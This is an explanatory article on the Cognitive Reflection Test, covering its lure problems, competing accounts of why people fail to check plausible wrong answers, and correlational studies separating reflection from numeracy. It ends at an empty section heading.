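# The Cognitive Reflection Test and why people do not check plausible answers

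## The test and why its wrong answers are easy to catch

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three short word problems that psychologists and economists use to study whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. Shane Frederick, then at the MIT Sloan School of Management, introduced it in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

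The first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong. A wrong answer that a problem immediately brings to mind is called a *lure*.

### Checking the lure

To *check* an answer is to test it against the conditions in the problem. The bat-and-ball problem has two, one about the total and one about the difference. If the ball costs $0.10 and the bat $1.00, then:

- Total: $1.00 + $0.10 = $1.10. This condition holds.
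- Difference: $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90. It should be $1.00, so this condition fails.

If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1.00 more, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20 instead of the stated $1.10. The wrong answer is plausible partly because a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat do add up to $1.10, so a person who checks only the total will find nothing wrong.

Finding the right answer takes a little algebra. Write *x* for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two prices must add up to 1.10:

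*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. These prices add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00, so both conditions hold.

Checking the answer takes less work than solving the problem. It requires one subtraction that most schoolchildren can do, so a person who could not set up the equation can still find out that 10 cents is wrong.

In the second problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the test-taker has to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The lure is 100 minutes. The correct answer is 5, because each machine takes five minutes to make a widget however many others are running. A one-line calculation is enough to rule out the lure, since in 100 minutes each machine would make 20 widgets and 100 machines would make 2,000.

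In the third problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting wrong answer is 24 days. Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues, in *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths*, suggest that people reach this answer by picturing steady growth, in which half the lake would take half the time. But a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25. The correct answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles from half the lake to all of it on the last day.

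### Evidence that the lure comes first

People could arrive at 10, 100 and 24 through slow but bad arithmetic, so Frederick had to show that these answers come to mind early. He found that they dominate among the wrong answers, which suggests a common cause but doesn't show when they come to mind. The corrections on respondents' papers are stronger evidence of the order. People often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, and Frederick never found the reverse. He doesn't report how many made this correction, so it is better evidence that the wrong answer comes first than of how often it does.

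He also compared the bat and ball with a problem in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Both problems can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, which gives (37 − 13) ÷ 2 = 12 cents for the bagel and (110 − 100) ÷ 2 = 5 cents for the ball. People miss the bat-and-ball problem far more often, even though its numbers are rounder. This is probably because $1.10 splits easily into $1.00 and 10 cents, whereas 37 cents has no obvious split, so people have to calculate.

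Frederick then asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had wrongly answered 10 cents estimated 92 percent, while those who had correctly answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent. Both estimates were far too high. Frederick suggests that the people who answered correctly had thought of 10 cents and rejected it, so they knew that some others would not, while those who answered 10 cents had not noticed any way to get the problem wrong.

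He explained the pattern using dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had named these System 1 and System 2. Recognizing a teacher's face is System 1 work because it happens at once and takes no effort. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places is System 2 work, and no answer comes to mind before you start calculating. The bat-and-ball problem involves both, since System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents and System 2 has to do the subtraction that would show it is wrong. The two labels are shorthand, and the test scores can be explained without assuming two separate mechanisms in the brain.

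Frederick called what the test measures *cognitive reflection*, which he defined as "the ability or disposition to resist reporting the response that first comes to mind." Some people may lack the ability to see past the lure, while others could do so easily but lack the disposition, and both get the same score. It is also unclear how much of the score simply reflects skill at arithmetic.

A related term is *fluency*, the ease with which a person reads, understands or recalls something. Ten cents is a fluent answer. Researchers can vary fluency by changing how a problem looks on the page. According to UBC Sauder's *Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT)*, an entry in the business school's inventory of psychological measures, Adam Alter and colleagues gave people the CRT in either an easy or a hard-to-read font in 2007. The group with the hard font scored higher. The comparison included only about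 forty people, so it is weak evidence for any general claim about fonts, but it shows how psychologists separate the ease of reading a problem from its content.

### Who took the test and how they scored

The bat-and-ball problem is older than the test. The blog post *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* recounts that it appeared in a 2002 chapter by Daniel Kahneman and Frederick. In a study at Princeton, Frederick noticed that students who answered 10 cents were also less patient when choosing between sooner and later rewards. He therefore added two more problems with the same kind of tempting wrong answer and asked whether the score would predict how people make decisions.

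Over 26 months starting in January 2003, he gave the three problems to 3,428 people in 35 studies. Most were undergraduates at universities in the American Midwest and Northeast, and he paid them $8 to fill in a 45-minute questionnaire. The instructions said that the problems varied in difficulty and asked people to answer as many as they could. They did not warn of a trap or advise people to check their answers. Respondents wrote a number in a blank and earned one point for each correct answer, for a score from 0 to 3. A lure earned no points, like any other wrong answer.

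The mean score was 1.24. A third of the respondents got nothing right, and 17 percent got everything right. Frederick's figures differ widely by site:

| Where people took the test | People | Mean score | None correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton University | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Boston fireworks display | 195 | 1.53 | 24% | 26% |
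| Carnegie Mellon University | 746 | 1.51 | 25% | 25% |
| Harvard University | 51 | 1.43 | 20% | 20% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| Online studies | 525 | 1.10 | 39% | 13% |
| Bowling Green University | 52 | 0.87 | 50% | 12% |
| University of Michigan, Dearborn | 154 | 0.83 | 51% | 6% |
| Michigan State University | 118 | 0.79 | 49% | 6% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
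| All sites | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

Some of these rows may be misleading. The Harvard respondents all sang in one student choir, and 42 of the 51 were women, who scored lower than men on average across the sites. The people at the fireworks display were picnicking with friends and family, and Frederick suspected that some had compared answers. The top row is still striking because about half of the MIT students missed at least one problem, though they can do this arithmetic without trouble.

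Frederick's sample leaned towards selective universities, so scores elsewhere might be lower. In *Cognitive Reflection Test*, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) pooled 118 later studies with 44,558 participants. They found that 38 percent got nothing right, slightly more than in Frederick's sample, and 18 percent got everything right. Only 32 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem, compared with 48 percent for the lily-pad problem.

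They also compared studies that had paid people for correct answers with studies that had not, and found no detectable difference in scores. If people missed the problems only because they could not be bothered, payment should have helped. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies differed in much besides payment. A single experiment that paid a random half of its participants would be better evidence.

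### Later versions

The original test has only three problems, so a person can get only four different scores. Many people score zero, and anyone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before may remember the answer. For these reasons Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich added four more arithmetic problems in 2014 to make a seven-item test. Other researchers wrote multiple-choice versions, which people finish faster and a computer can score. UBC Sauder's *Cognitive Reflection Test* entry for these versions gives the bat-and-ball problem with either two options (5 and 10 pence) or four (1, 5, 9 and 10 pence). People taking these versions only have to recognize the correct answer instead of working it out.

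Another complaint was that people who are bad at mathematics or anxious about it will do badly on the test however reflective they are, and adding more arithmetic problems did not address this. Sirota and Dewberry's team therefore built a verbal test that needs no calculation. They collected or wrote 46 candidate questions and kept ten after trials with British and American participants. In one, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and participants are asked what place the runner is in now. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second, because the leader is still ahead. In another, a plane crashes on the border between the United States and Canada, and participants are asked where to bury the survivors. The mean score among 270 people, mostly students, was 4.21 out of ten, so the test was not easy even without arithmetic.

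A person can test "first place" against the race, much as one tests 10 cents against the two prices. Some of these questions, such as the one about the plane, need a slightly different check. No country is correct, because the question wrongly assumes that survivors need burying, and someone who tests only the answer may miss this.

### Producing, checking and correcting

People can get a CRT problem wrong in several ways, as three hypothetical people working on the bat-and-ball problem show. Ann thinks of the lure, 10 cents, but subtracts it from $1.00, gets a difference of 90 cents, and goes on to find the correct answer, 5 cents. Ben thinks of 10 cents and writes it down without checking. Carol checks 10 cents and sees that the difference is 90 cents instead of the required $1.00, but she fails to correct her answer because she cannot find a better one, so she hands in 10 cents anyway.

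Ben and Carol get the same score for the same answer, but they need different help. A reminder to check might be enough for Ben, but Carol has already checked and would do better with a lesson in algebra. Changing the numbers might remove the lure for both of them, as it does with the banana and the bagel, although Carol would still have an equation to solve.

Frederick thought people like Carol were rare. He wrote that anyone who reflected for even a moment would see that 10 cents could not be right, and that catching the error was as good as solving the problem, because nearly everyone who did not answer 10 cents answered 5. But that last point covers only the people who gave up 10 cents. Carol kept it, so she is counted with Ben. Later experiments found real people like her, some of whom keep 10 cents even with the contrary arithmetic in front of them. Final answers alone therefore cannot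 show how many of the people who wrote 10 cents never checked it.

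## Explanations of why people skip the check

People who answer that the ball costs 10 cents either didn't check the answer or checked it and still gave it. They may skip the check because they dislike the effort, because the answer feels right, or because the effort outweighs the likely benefit. They may also check against a misread question, check too loosely, or find the error but be unable to think of a better answer. One person can fit several of these descriptions, so an explanation is useful only if some result would count against it.

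### Avoiding effort

The earliest explanation is that people dislike hard thinking and do little of it unprompted. Kahneman and Frederick introduced the bat-and-ball problem in their 2002 chapter *Representativeness Revisited*. They took the error as a sign that people often settle for a plausible answer that comes to mind quickly. Kahneman later put it more strongly in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, writing that people seem to find mental effort mildly unpleasant and avoid it as much as they can (quoted in the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*).

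In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) explained the missing check in terms he called anthropomorphic. In his account, System 1 produces impressions, and System 2 endorses them, at least passively, when a person makes a judgment. System 2's monitoring is normally lax, so some wrong impressions get through. He reported that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the bat-and-ball problem wrong. He concluded that they had clearly not checked their answers, although final answers alone cannot establish that.

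Stanovich and West developed the idea under the name *cognitive miser*, meaning someone who uses the way of thinking that takes the least effort. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, a chapter from a 2016 book with West and Toplak, Stanovich starts from the point that people have several ways of tackling any task. The powerful ones are slow, take up attention and can be very unpleasant to keep going, so people lean towards the easier ones. Miserly thinking in his sense can include deliberate thought. Some people never get past System 1, others try to hold back the first answer and fail, and still others think deliberately but work only with their first picture of the problem.

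Stanovich also offers an explanation for why capable people get caught out. People taking an intelligence test know that they need to think carefully, but people solving a problem like the bat and ball have to recognize that need themselves, as well as do the thinking.

In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues derived a prediction from the purest version of this explanation. The people who answer fastest should mostly give the lure and the people who take longest should mostly be right, so time spent and CRT score should have a strong positive correlation. A weak correlation would count against the explanation.

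Motivation should matter too. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) describe a family of models in which people may or may not deliberate after their first answer, depending on their mental resources, time and motivation. On that view, paying people should make them check more, and giving them a second task that occupies their memory should make them check less. If neither changed how often people gave the lure, dislike of effort would be a poor explanation. The pooled studies that found no effect of payment raise some doubt about it, though the comparison was loose.

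### An answer that feels right

The miser explanation does not explain why people who dislike mental effort sometimes make it anyway. In 2009, Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, proposed that fast thinking produces an answer along with a *feeling of rightness* (described in Ackerman and Thompson, 2017). People tend to keep the answer when this feeling is strong and are more likely to start thinking it over when it is weak.

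The feeling depends partly on fluency, or how easily an answer comes to mind. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) explains that a biased answer that comes easily, as ten cents does, may create a strong sense of being correct, which makes further analysis seem unnecessary.

In his lecture, Kahneman gave another reason why doubt may not arise by itself. He showed an ambiguous shape that people read as a letter when it appears among letters and as a number when it appears among numbers. Someone who sees only one version does not realize that another reading was possible. He argued that intuition works in a similar way, and that doubt belongs to System 2 because it requires thinking of two incompatible things about the same question. If doubt itself depends on careful thinking, a wrong answer that comes to mind easily may never raise the doubt that would lead the solver to check it.

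In a separate review, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) distinguish the feeling of rightness, which concerns the first answer, from two other judgments. A *feeling of error* is the sense that something has gone wrong. *Final confidence* is how likely a person thinks their final answer is to be correct. A solver can begin with a strong feeling of rightness and finish with low confidence, as we would expect of someone who checked 10 cents and could not correct it.

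Unlike the cognitive miser, a person misled by a feeling of rightness would willingly spend 20 seconds checking an answer if something seemed wrong. Extra pay should therefore have little effect on this person, and a warning should have a large one. The explanation would fail if people with a weak feeling of rightness reconsidered their answers no more often than people with a strong one. It would also be weakened if most people who gave the lure already sensed a problem, and Wim De Neys and colleagues have reported lowered confidence among people who answer 10 cents.

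### Answering a different question

Kahneman and Frederick also proposed *attribute substitution* as a general model of intuitive judgment. In this model, people who have to judge a quantity that is hard to assess instead judge a related one that comes to mind more readily, and report the result as if it answered the original question.

De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé applied the idea to the bat and ball. They suggested that people take "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" to mean "the bat costs $1.00." With *x* for the price of the ball in cents, the two questions are:

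- The question asked: the bat costs 100 + *x*, so 100 + 2*x* = 110 and *x* = 5.
- The question answered: the bat costs 100, so 100 + *x* = 110 and *x* = 10.

10 cents is the correct answer to the question as the person has misread it, so it passes a check against that version. A careful person who checks this way will become more confident in the answer. Telling her to check again will help only if she rereads the original wording.

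Researchers can compare the bat-and-ball problem with an easier one that simple subtraction solves correctly. In a replication of the De Neys experiment, Machalani (2020) used a magazine and a banana that cost $2.90 together. The magazine costs $2, so the banana costs 90 cents. If people turn the bat-and-ball problem into one of this kind without noticing, they should be equally sure of both answers. Lower confidence in the answer of 10 cents would show that people at least partly notice the change.

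*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes another test, from a 2013 draft by Meyer, Spunt and Frederick, in which people were asked to recall the problem after solving it. Of those who had answered 5 cents, 94 percent recalled it correctly, compared with 61 percent of those who had answered 10 cents. The gap is consistent with substitution, but most people who answered 10 cents still remembered the right question. Some of the others may have misremembered it because of the answer they had given.

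The same draft tested whether people were missing the crucial phrase "more than the ball." Printing it in bold raised the share of correct answers only from 24 to 29 percent, and printing the original problem together with the easier one raised it to 35 percent. If misreading were the only cause of the errors, drawing attention to the phrase should have raised the share much more.

It is also unclear whether people substitute unknowingly. Hoover and Healy challenge that part of the theory and test whether people who answer incorrectly are aware of the phrase "more than". *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that they often know how they got there. People can know that they subtracted without knowing that subtraction answers a different question, so this finding weakens the claim that the process is automatic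 more than the claim that people substitute.

### Checking too loosely

A person may read the question correctly, check the answer and still accept it. Andrew Meyer of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Frederick argued in 2023 that many people are *approximate checkers*, who accept an answer if it nearly fits. Nearly everyone can do the two sums that the check requires, so Meyer and Frederick infer from the high error rate that people either don't do the sums or do them and draw the wrong conclusion. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) describes their paper.

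Ten cents can easily pass a loose check because it gives the exact total and misses the required difference by only 10 cents out of 100. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* collects some online comments that show how loosely people can read a condition. One commenter asked why the ball could not cost 3 or 4 cents, since the bat would still cost more than $1. This person treated the total as fixed and the difference as a rough minimum. A few comments cannot show how common that is, but they offer a rare look at how people reason about the problem.

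Meyer and Frederick also considered why people would hold on to a wrong answer when nobody who is asked directly believes that $1.00 and $0.10 differ by $1.00. They compared the error with confirmation bias, in which a first interpretation gets in the way of a better one, and with the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar operation keeps people from noticing an important feature of the task. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when people have put very little thought into them and simple logic contradicts them.

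If people check their answers only loosely, they should catch large errors more often than small ones. Suppose the bat and ball still cost $1.10 together but the bat costs only 60 cents more than the ball. Subtraction now suggests 50 cents for the ball, which leaves 60 cents for the bat and a difference of 10 cents instead of 60. People should notice an error that large even with a loose check. Substitution predicts no such improvement, because 50 cents is the right answer to the misread question ("the bat costs 60 cents"), just as 10 cents is the right answer when the original is misread as "the bat costs $1."

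If people check answers only approximately, they should catch gross misfits more often than near misses. Consistent with this, Meyer and Frederick found that people did better as the price difference shrank. But changing the numbers also removes the convenient split into $1.00 and 10 cents, which could also explain the improvement.

### Lacking the skill to find a better answer

Some people may not know how to solve the problem. Stanovich uses the word *mindware*, coined by the cognitive scientist David Perkins, for the rules and knowledge needed to work out a correct answer. He describes a scale of how well a person has learned them. At the bottom, the person has not learned the relevant rule, so nothing conflicts with the first answer. In the middle, the person knows the rule but has to apply it with effort, and may not see the need to or may fail to hold back the first answer. At the top,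 the rule is so familiar that the correct answer comes to mind first, and the person has no wrong answer to override.

The CRT is an imperfect measure of reflection because some people think hard and still fail, while people at the top of the scale can succeed without thinking hard. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* claims that its author is near the top for two of the problems. The correct answers about widgets and lily pads seem obvious to the author at once, but the bat and ball problem takes a minute of staring.

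Stanovich's group changed its position on whether the CRT depends on knowledge. Stupple and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Toplak, West and Stanovich denied that the test's predictive power had anything to do with gaps in knowledge. The three later accepted that the test depends at least moderately on mindware (learned knowledge and procedures), and that even the bat-and-ball problem is easier for people who calculate automatically. Sinayev and Peters (2015) also hold that CRT problems require numeric ability. Their paper, *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, examines how much of the test's link with good decisions comes from that ability.

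A lack of algebra explains well why people do not find 5 cents, but it explains much less well why they do not notice that 10 cents is wrong, since rejecting it takes one subtraction. The skill explanation works only if people see the error and answer 10 cents anyway, as Carol does, or do not realize that the two conditions allow only one answer.

If people fail because they lack the skill to solve the problem, they should often be slow as well as wrong. Stupple and colleagues suggest that some are "cognitive wastrels" rather than misers, because they spend a lot of effort on a strategy that doesn't work. Slowing people down should then help only those who already know what to do. In experiments by Thompson and colleagues, hard-to-read print slowed people in general, but only those with higher SAT scores seemed to benefit, and that result is disputed. The explanation would fail if nearly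 everyone who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem found the correct answer, 5 cents, as soon as someone told them that 10 was wrong.

### When a check is not worth its cost

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision because nobody can check everything, though the explanations so far all treat a missing or failed check as a fault. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and attention settle for what is good enough, and Stanovich lists his papers of the 1950s among the early work on miserly thinking. Applied to the CRT, Simon's argument implies that people skip a check when it isn't worth the effort.

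Whether a check pays depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, as the person sees it
- *d*, the chance that a check would find and repair the error
- *L*, the loss from leaving the error in place
- *c*, the cost of checking

A check saves *L* only if the answer is wrong and the check repairs it, so its expected benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

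This assumes that the person cares only about average gains and that checking never spoils a correct answer.

If a check takes 20 seconds and the person values time at $12 an hour, the check costs $12 × 20 / 3,600, or about 6.7 cents. Suppose the check has a 0.8 chance (*d*) of fixing a wrong answer. If an error costs 20 cents, checking pays only when the chance that the answer is wrong (*p*) exceeds 0.067 / (0.8 × 0.20), or about 42 percent. If an error costs $20, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer has good reason to skip the check in the first case and almost none in the second. Frederick's respondents received the same $8 whatever they answered, so their loss from an error was close to zero.

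The weak point in this reasoning is *p*, the chance of being wrong. A person can estimate how long a check will take and often knows how serious an error would be, but would have to do the check to learn *p*. People instead estimate it from how right the answer feels. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* draws on research in which answers that come quickly and easily feel more right and seem to need less deliberation. People therefore estimate a low *p* when a wrong answer comes to mind easily.

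Frederick's respondents give an idea of how far off people's estimates of *p* can be. Those who answered 10 cents thought that 92 percent of people would solve the problem. If they gave themselves the same odds, their *p* was 8 percent, and a check would be worth making only if an error cost more than about $1.04. In the later pooled studies, 68 percent of people got the problem wrong, and at that *p* a check is worth making once an error costs more than about 12 cents. For people who felt only 1 percent doubt, an error would have to cost more than $8. People who underestimate *p* this much could apply the inequality correctly and still skip a check that they should have made.

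Ease is generally a reasonable guide to whether an answer is right. Stanovich distinguishes benign environments, in which people have well-practiced cues and nobody is trying to exploit their automatic responses, from hostile ones such as advertising. For familiar sums, an answer that comes easily is usually right. Frederick chose his problems because the answer that comes easily is wrong.

The other explanations also fit the inequality. Dislike of effort raises *c*, while misreading the question, checking loosely and lacking the skill to correct an error all lower *d*. If a loose check repairs only one error in ten, a check with 20 cents at stake is not worth making, however much a person doubts the answer, so some people who check badly may be right to skip it.

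To test the economic explanation, researchers could ask people how likely their answer is to be wrong and then vary the stakes. With the figures above, a person who reports a 5 percent chance of error should skip the check when 20 cents is at stake and check when $20 is. If such people skip the check just as often at $20, they are not economizing, although a strong dislike of effort could still explain their behavior.

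### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can warn people that many get the problem wrong, pay them well for a correct answer, or give them the hint that 10 cents is not the answer. They can also ask how confident people are in the lure, or slow their reading with hard-to-read print. The predictions below treat each explanation as if it were the only one at work:

| Explanation | Warning | High stakes | Hint | Confidence in the lure | Slower reading |
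|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding effort | Some gain, if it makes people willing to work | Large gain | Large gain, since the cheap answer is gone | May be low, since people know they have not checked | Little gain, since it adds to the work |
| Feels right | Large gain, since it supplies the missing doubt | Small gain, since people see nothing to fix | Large gain | High | Gain, if the answer comes less easily |
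| Different question | Little gain, unless people reread | Little gain, unless people reread | Gain, if it sends people back to the wording | As high as on the easier problem | Gain, if people notice "more than the ball" |
| Loose checking | Small gain, since people repeat the loose check | Gain only if people check more exactly | Gain, since people must drop the near fit | Fairly high, and lower when the lure fits badly | Little gain |
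| Missing skill | None | None | Little gain, since people cannot find 5 cents | Low for people who see the error, high for the rest | Gain only for people who have the skill |
| Not worth the cost | Gain, if it raises *p* enough | Gain once *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c* | Large gain, since *p* rises to 1 | High enough that checking does not pay | Gain only if it raises *p* |

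## Correlational studies of what the test measures

A low CRT score could mean that a person accepted the first answer without question, or that they are weak at arithmetic. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations by giving the same people the CRT and other tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. They usually measure this with the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two scores have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so if two scores have a correlation of 0.5, each accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

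If the CRT measures only arithmetic ability, an ordinary mathematics test of similar difficulty should predict whatever the CRT predicts. If the CRT also measures reflection, it should predict some things better than the mathematics test does, especially judgments in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

### Prediction beyond intelligence

Toplak, West and Stanovich argued in 2011 that the CRT measures reflection. They gave 346 university students the three CRT problems, 15 well-known problems on which people tend to show biases, and five logic problems. In one logic problem, students had to judge whether "roses are living things" follows from "all living things need water" and "roses need water." It doesn't, although the conclusion is true. The mean CRT score was 0.7 out of three, and 56 percent of the students solved none of the CRT problems.

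CRT scores correlated 0.49 with the combined score on the bias and logic problems, while an intelligence measure made up of vocabulary and pattern problems correlated 0.41 with it. The three researchers then tested how much the CRT added to the predictions from their other measures. Intelligence accounted for 17.3 percent of the variation in the combined score. Tests of working memory, task switching and inhibition added 5.6 percentage points, and questionnaires about thinking habits added 2.1. The CRT, entered last, added another 11.2.

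In a further analysis, they counted working memory as part of cognitive ability and worked out which measures overlapped. The CRT by itself accounts for about 24 percent of the variation (0.49 squared). Of this, 10.8 percentage points were unique to the CRT and 12.5 overlapped with cognitive ability, so the test shared slightly more than half of its predictive power with ability tests.

Toplak and her colleagues attribute the rest to miserly thinking, which intelligence tests miss because test-takers are told to do their best. Stupple and colleagues say the view that low scorers are cognitive misers comes largely from this result. But the 2011 battery had no test of numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers. The closest was a working-memory task in which students added digits at speed. Several of the bias problems involve probabilities or sample sizes, so numeracy could have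 raised scores on both the bias problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test.

### Separating the lure from other wrong answers

Sinayev and Peters set out to fill this gap. Because the usual scoring treats the lure like any other wrong answer, they computed two scores for each person:

- Reflection: the share of all answers that were not the lure, whether right or wrong
- Calculation: the share of those non-lure answers that were correct

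The share of correct answers is the share of people who avoid the lure multiplied by the share of those people who then find the right answer. In their first study, of 1,413 people in an American internet panel, 78 percent answered the bat-and-ball problem with the lure, 10 cents, 14 percent answered correctly and 8 percent gave some other wrong answer. Of the 22 percent who avoided the lure, about 64 percent (14 ÷ 22) found the right answer. More than a third of this group still got it wrong, although Frederick had written that catching the error was as good as solving the problem.

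Sinayev and Peters then asked which score predicted sound judgment. One measure was whether people's estimates of risk were consistent. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance of driving for five years without an accident and a 40 percent chance of having one is inconsistent, because the two should add up to 100 percent. Higher calculation scores predicted fewer such inconsistencies, but reflection scores did not predict them once Sinayev and Peters controlled for calculation.

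A second study, with 1,478 people, added choices for real money and questions about personal finances. Calculation and a separate numeracy scale predicted fewer biases, and again reflection had no independent effect. Of the three, only numeracy independently predicted better finances. In the study's model, a person who solved one of the six numeracy problems would report good outcomes on 78.5 percent of the financial questions, compared with 85 percent for a person who solved five. None of the study's models accounted for more than 9 percent of the variation, so even numeracy was not a strong predictor.

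Sinayev and Peters's scoring has two weaknesses. A person who gives the lure every time has no calculation score, since there are no other answers to judge. About 24 percent of the people in the second study did this. They were given a zero, although estimating the missing scores from education, numeracy and other traits led to the same results. Random or careless answers also count as reflection, because they are rarely the lure.

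Numeracy and reflection are also hard to treat as rival explanations, because noticing that 10 cents is wrong takes a little arithmetic, as Sinayev and Peters themselves point out. In the first study, reflection scores had a correlation of 0.46 with numeracy. People who are comfortable with numbers may check more because checking is easier for them. If so, an analysis that controls for numeracy also removes some of the effect of checking.

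Pennycook and Ross (2016), in a *Commentary* on the paper, objected that it had looked at the wrong outcomes. Payment gives everyone a reason to think, so differences in people's willingness to think should matter least when they are paid. They applied the same scoring to earlier data on religious belief, traditional moral values and moral judgments based on disgust, none of which requires calculation. Reflection predicted all three, but calculation and numeracy predicted none. They accepted that numeracy matters for CRT scores and that researchers who favor dual-process theory had paid it too little attention. The two sets of results are compatible if numeracy matters more than reflection for judgments about numbers and less for beliefs.

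### A joint test by the two sides

Some studies make a stricter comparison, between the CRT and mathematics problems that have no lure. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, used items from a bank of standard problems and concluded that CRT items are very good mathematics problems but not a "special" category of them. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, reached a similar conclusion, finding that largely the same traits explained scores on the CRT and on a numeracy test without lures.

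Attali and Bar-Hillel then joined Meyer, Frederick and Kahneman, who held the opposite view, in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together to settle a dispute. For *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), they gave 4,407 people online an eight-item CRT and eight problems from the mathematics section of the Graduate Record Exam, a test for admission to American graduate schools. The new CRT items work like the old ones. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. 26 percent gave the correct price of the hammer, $15, and 67 percent gave the lure, $30.

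The participants also answered questions of four other kinds:

- Numeracy: eight exercises in plain arithmetic
- Beliefs: 17 items on evolution, religion, the paranormal, and grammatical but meaningless sentences that sound profound
- Preferences: nine choices between sooner and later rewards or between sure and risky ones
- Nonmathematical reflection: eight questions with a tempting wrong answer and little or no mathematics

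The CRT and the mathematics test had a correlation of 0.75, so people who did well on one usually did well on the other. To see what each contributed, Meyer and colleagues used both to predict the other four scores. A test's weight is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted score rises when that test's score rises by one standard deviation and the other test's score stays the same. For numeracy, the mathematics test had the larger weight, 0.51 against 0.22 for the CRT. The CRT had the larger weight for the other three scores: 0.29 against 0.17 for beliefs, 0.23 against 0.09 for preferences, and 0.46 against 0.12 for nonmathematical reflection.

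Eight mathematics problems measure ability imprecisely, so the CRT might only be picking up some of the ability they miss. To test this, Meyer and colleagues estimated what an infinitely long version of the mathematics test would predict. They made no such correction to the CRT, which biases the comparison against it. The CRT's weights still fell only slightly, to 0.24, 0.21 and 0.42. This is strong evidence that the CRT is more than a mathematics test, and it is more persuasive because two people who had argued otherwise co-wrote the paper.

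### The second chance

The study's other test came after the questions on beliefs, preferences and reflection. The researchers showed participants the CRT and mathematics items they had missed, along with their wrong answers, and let them try again. Participants had not known they would get a second try. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, counting both the items people solved the first time and those they corrected.

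To solve a CRT problem at the first attempt, a person has to doubt the lure and then work out the right answer. People who learn that their answer is wrong no longer need to doubt it on their own, but they still have to do the mathematics. Second-chance scores should therefore depend more on mathematical skill and less on the habit of questioning a first answer. Ben, who wrote 10 cents without checking, can now find 5 cents, while Carol, who could not solve the problem, still cannot. Ben and Carol have the same first score, but Ben's second-chance score matches that of Ann, who was right the first time.

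Meyer and colleagues used the first and second scores together to predict the other measures, with these weights:

| Predicted measure | First CRT score | Second-chance score |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics test | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Beliefs | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Time and risk preferences | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Nonmathematical reflection | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Removing careless errors improved the CRT's predictions of the two mathematical measures. If mathematical skill were behind all of the test's predictions, the others should have improved too. But for preferences and nonmathematical reflection, nearly all the predictive power lay in the first score, which still depends on whether people doubt the lure unprompted. For beliefs, the two scores were about equally predictive, and Meyer and colleagues report that the second chance had different effects on different belief items.

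The improvement was modest. The average participant missed 5.3 items and corrected 1.2 of them, or about 23 percent. These corrections show that some people could have solved problems that they got wrong. The other 77 percent may not all reflect a lack of skill, because participants had answered about 50 questions by then and some may have left their old answers alone. Experiments that tell people the lure is wrong while they are still working on the problem give a better estimate of how many can find the answer.

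The researchers also argued that mathematical skill and nonmathematical reflection together explain everything the CRT predicts, but they acknowledged that this stronger claim relies heavily on statistical corrections for measurement error. The nonmathematical questions are also trick questions, so a person who has learned to expect tricks in surveys could do well on both tests without being especially reflective elsewhere. That wariness is a less obvious explanation for the link with patience or risk-taking, because there is no trick to spot there.

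### Overlap with intelligence

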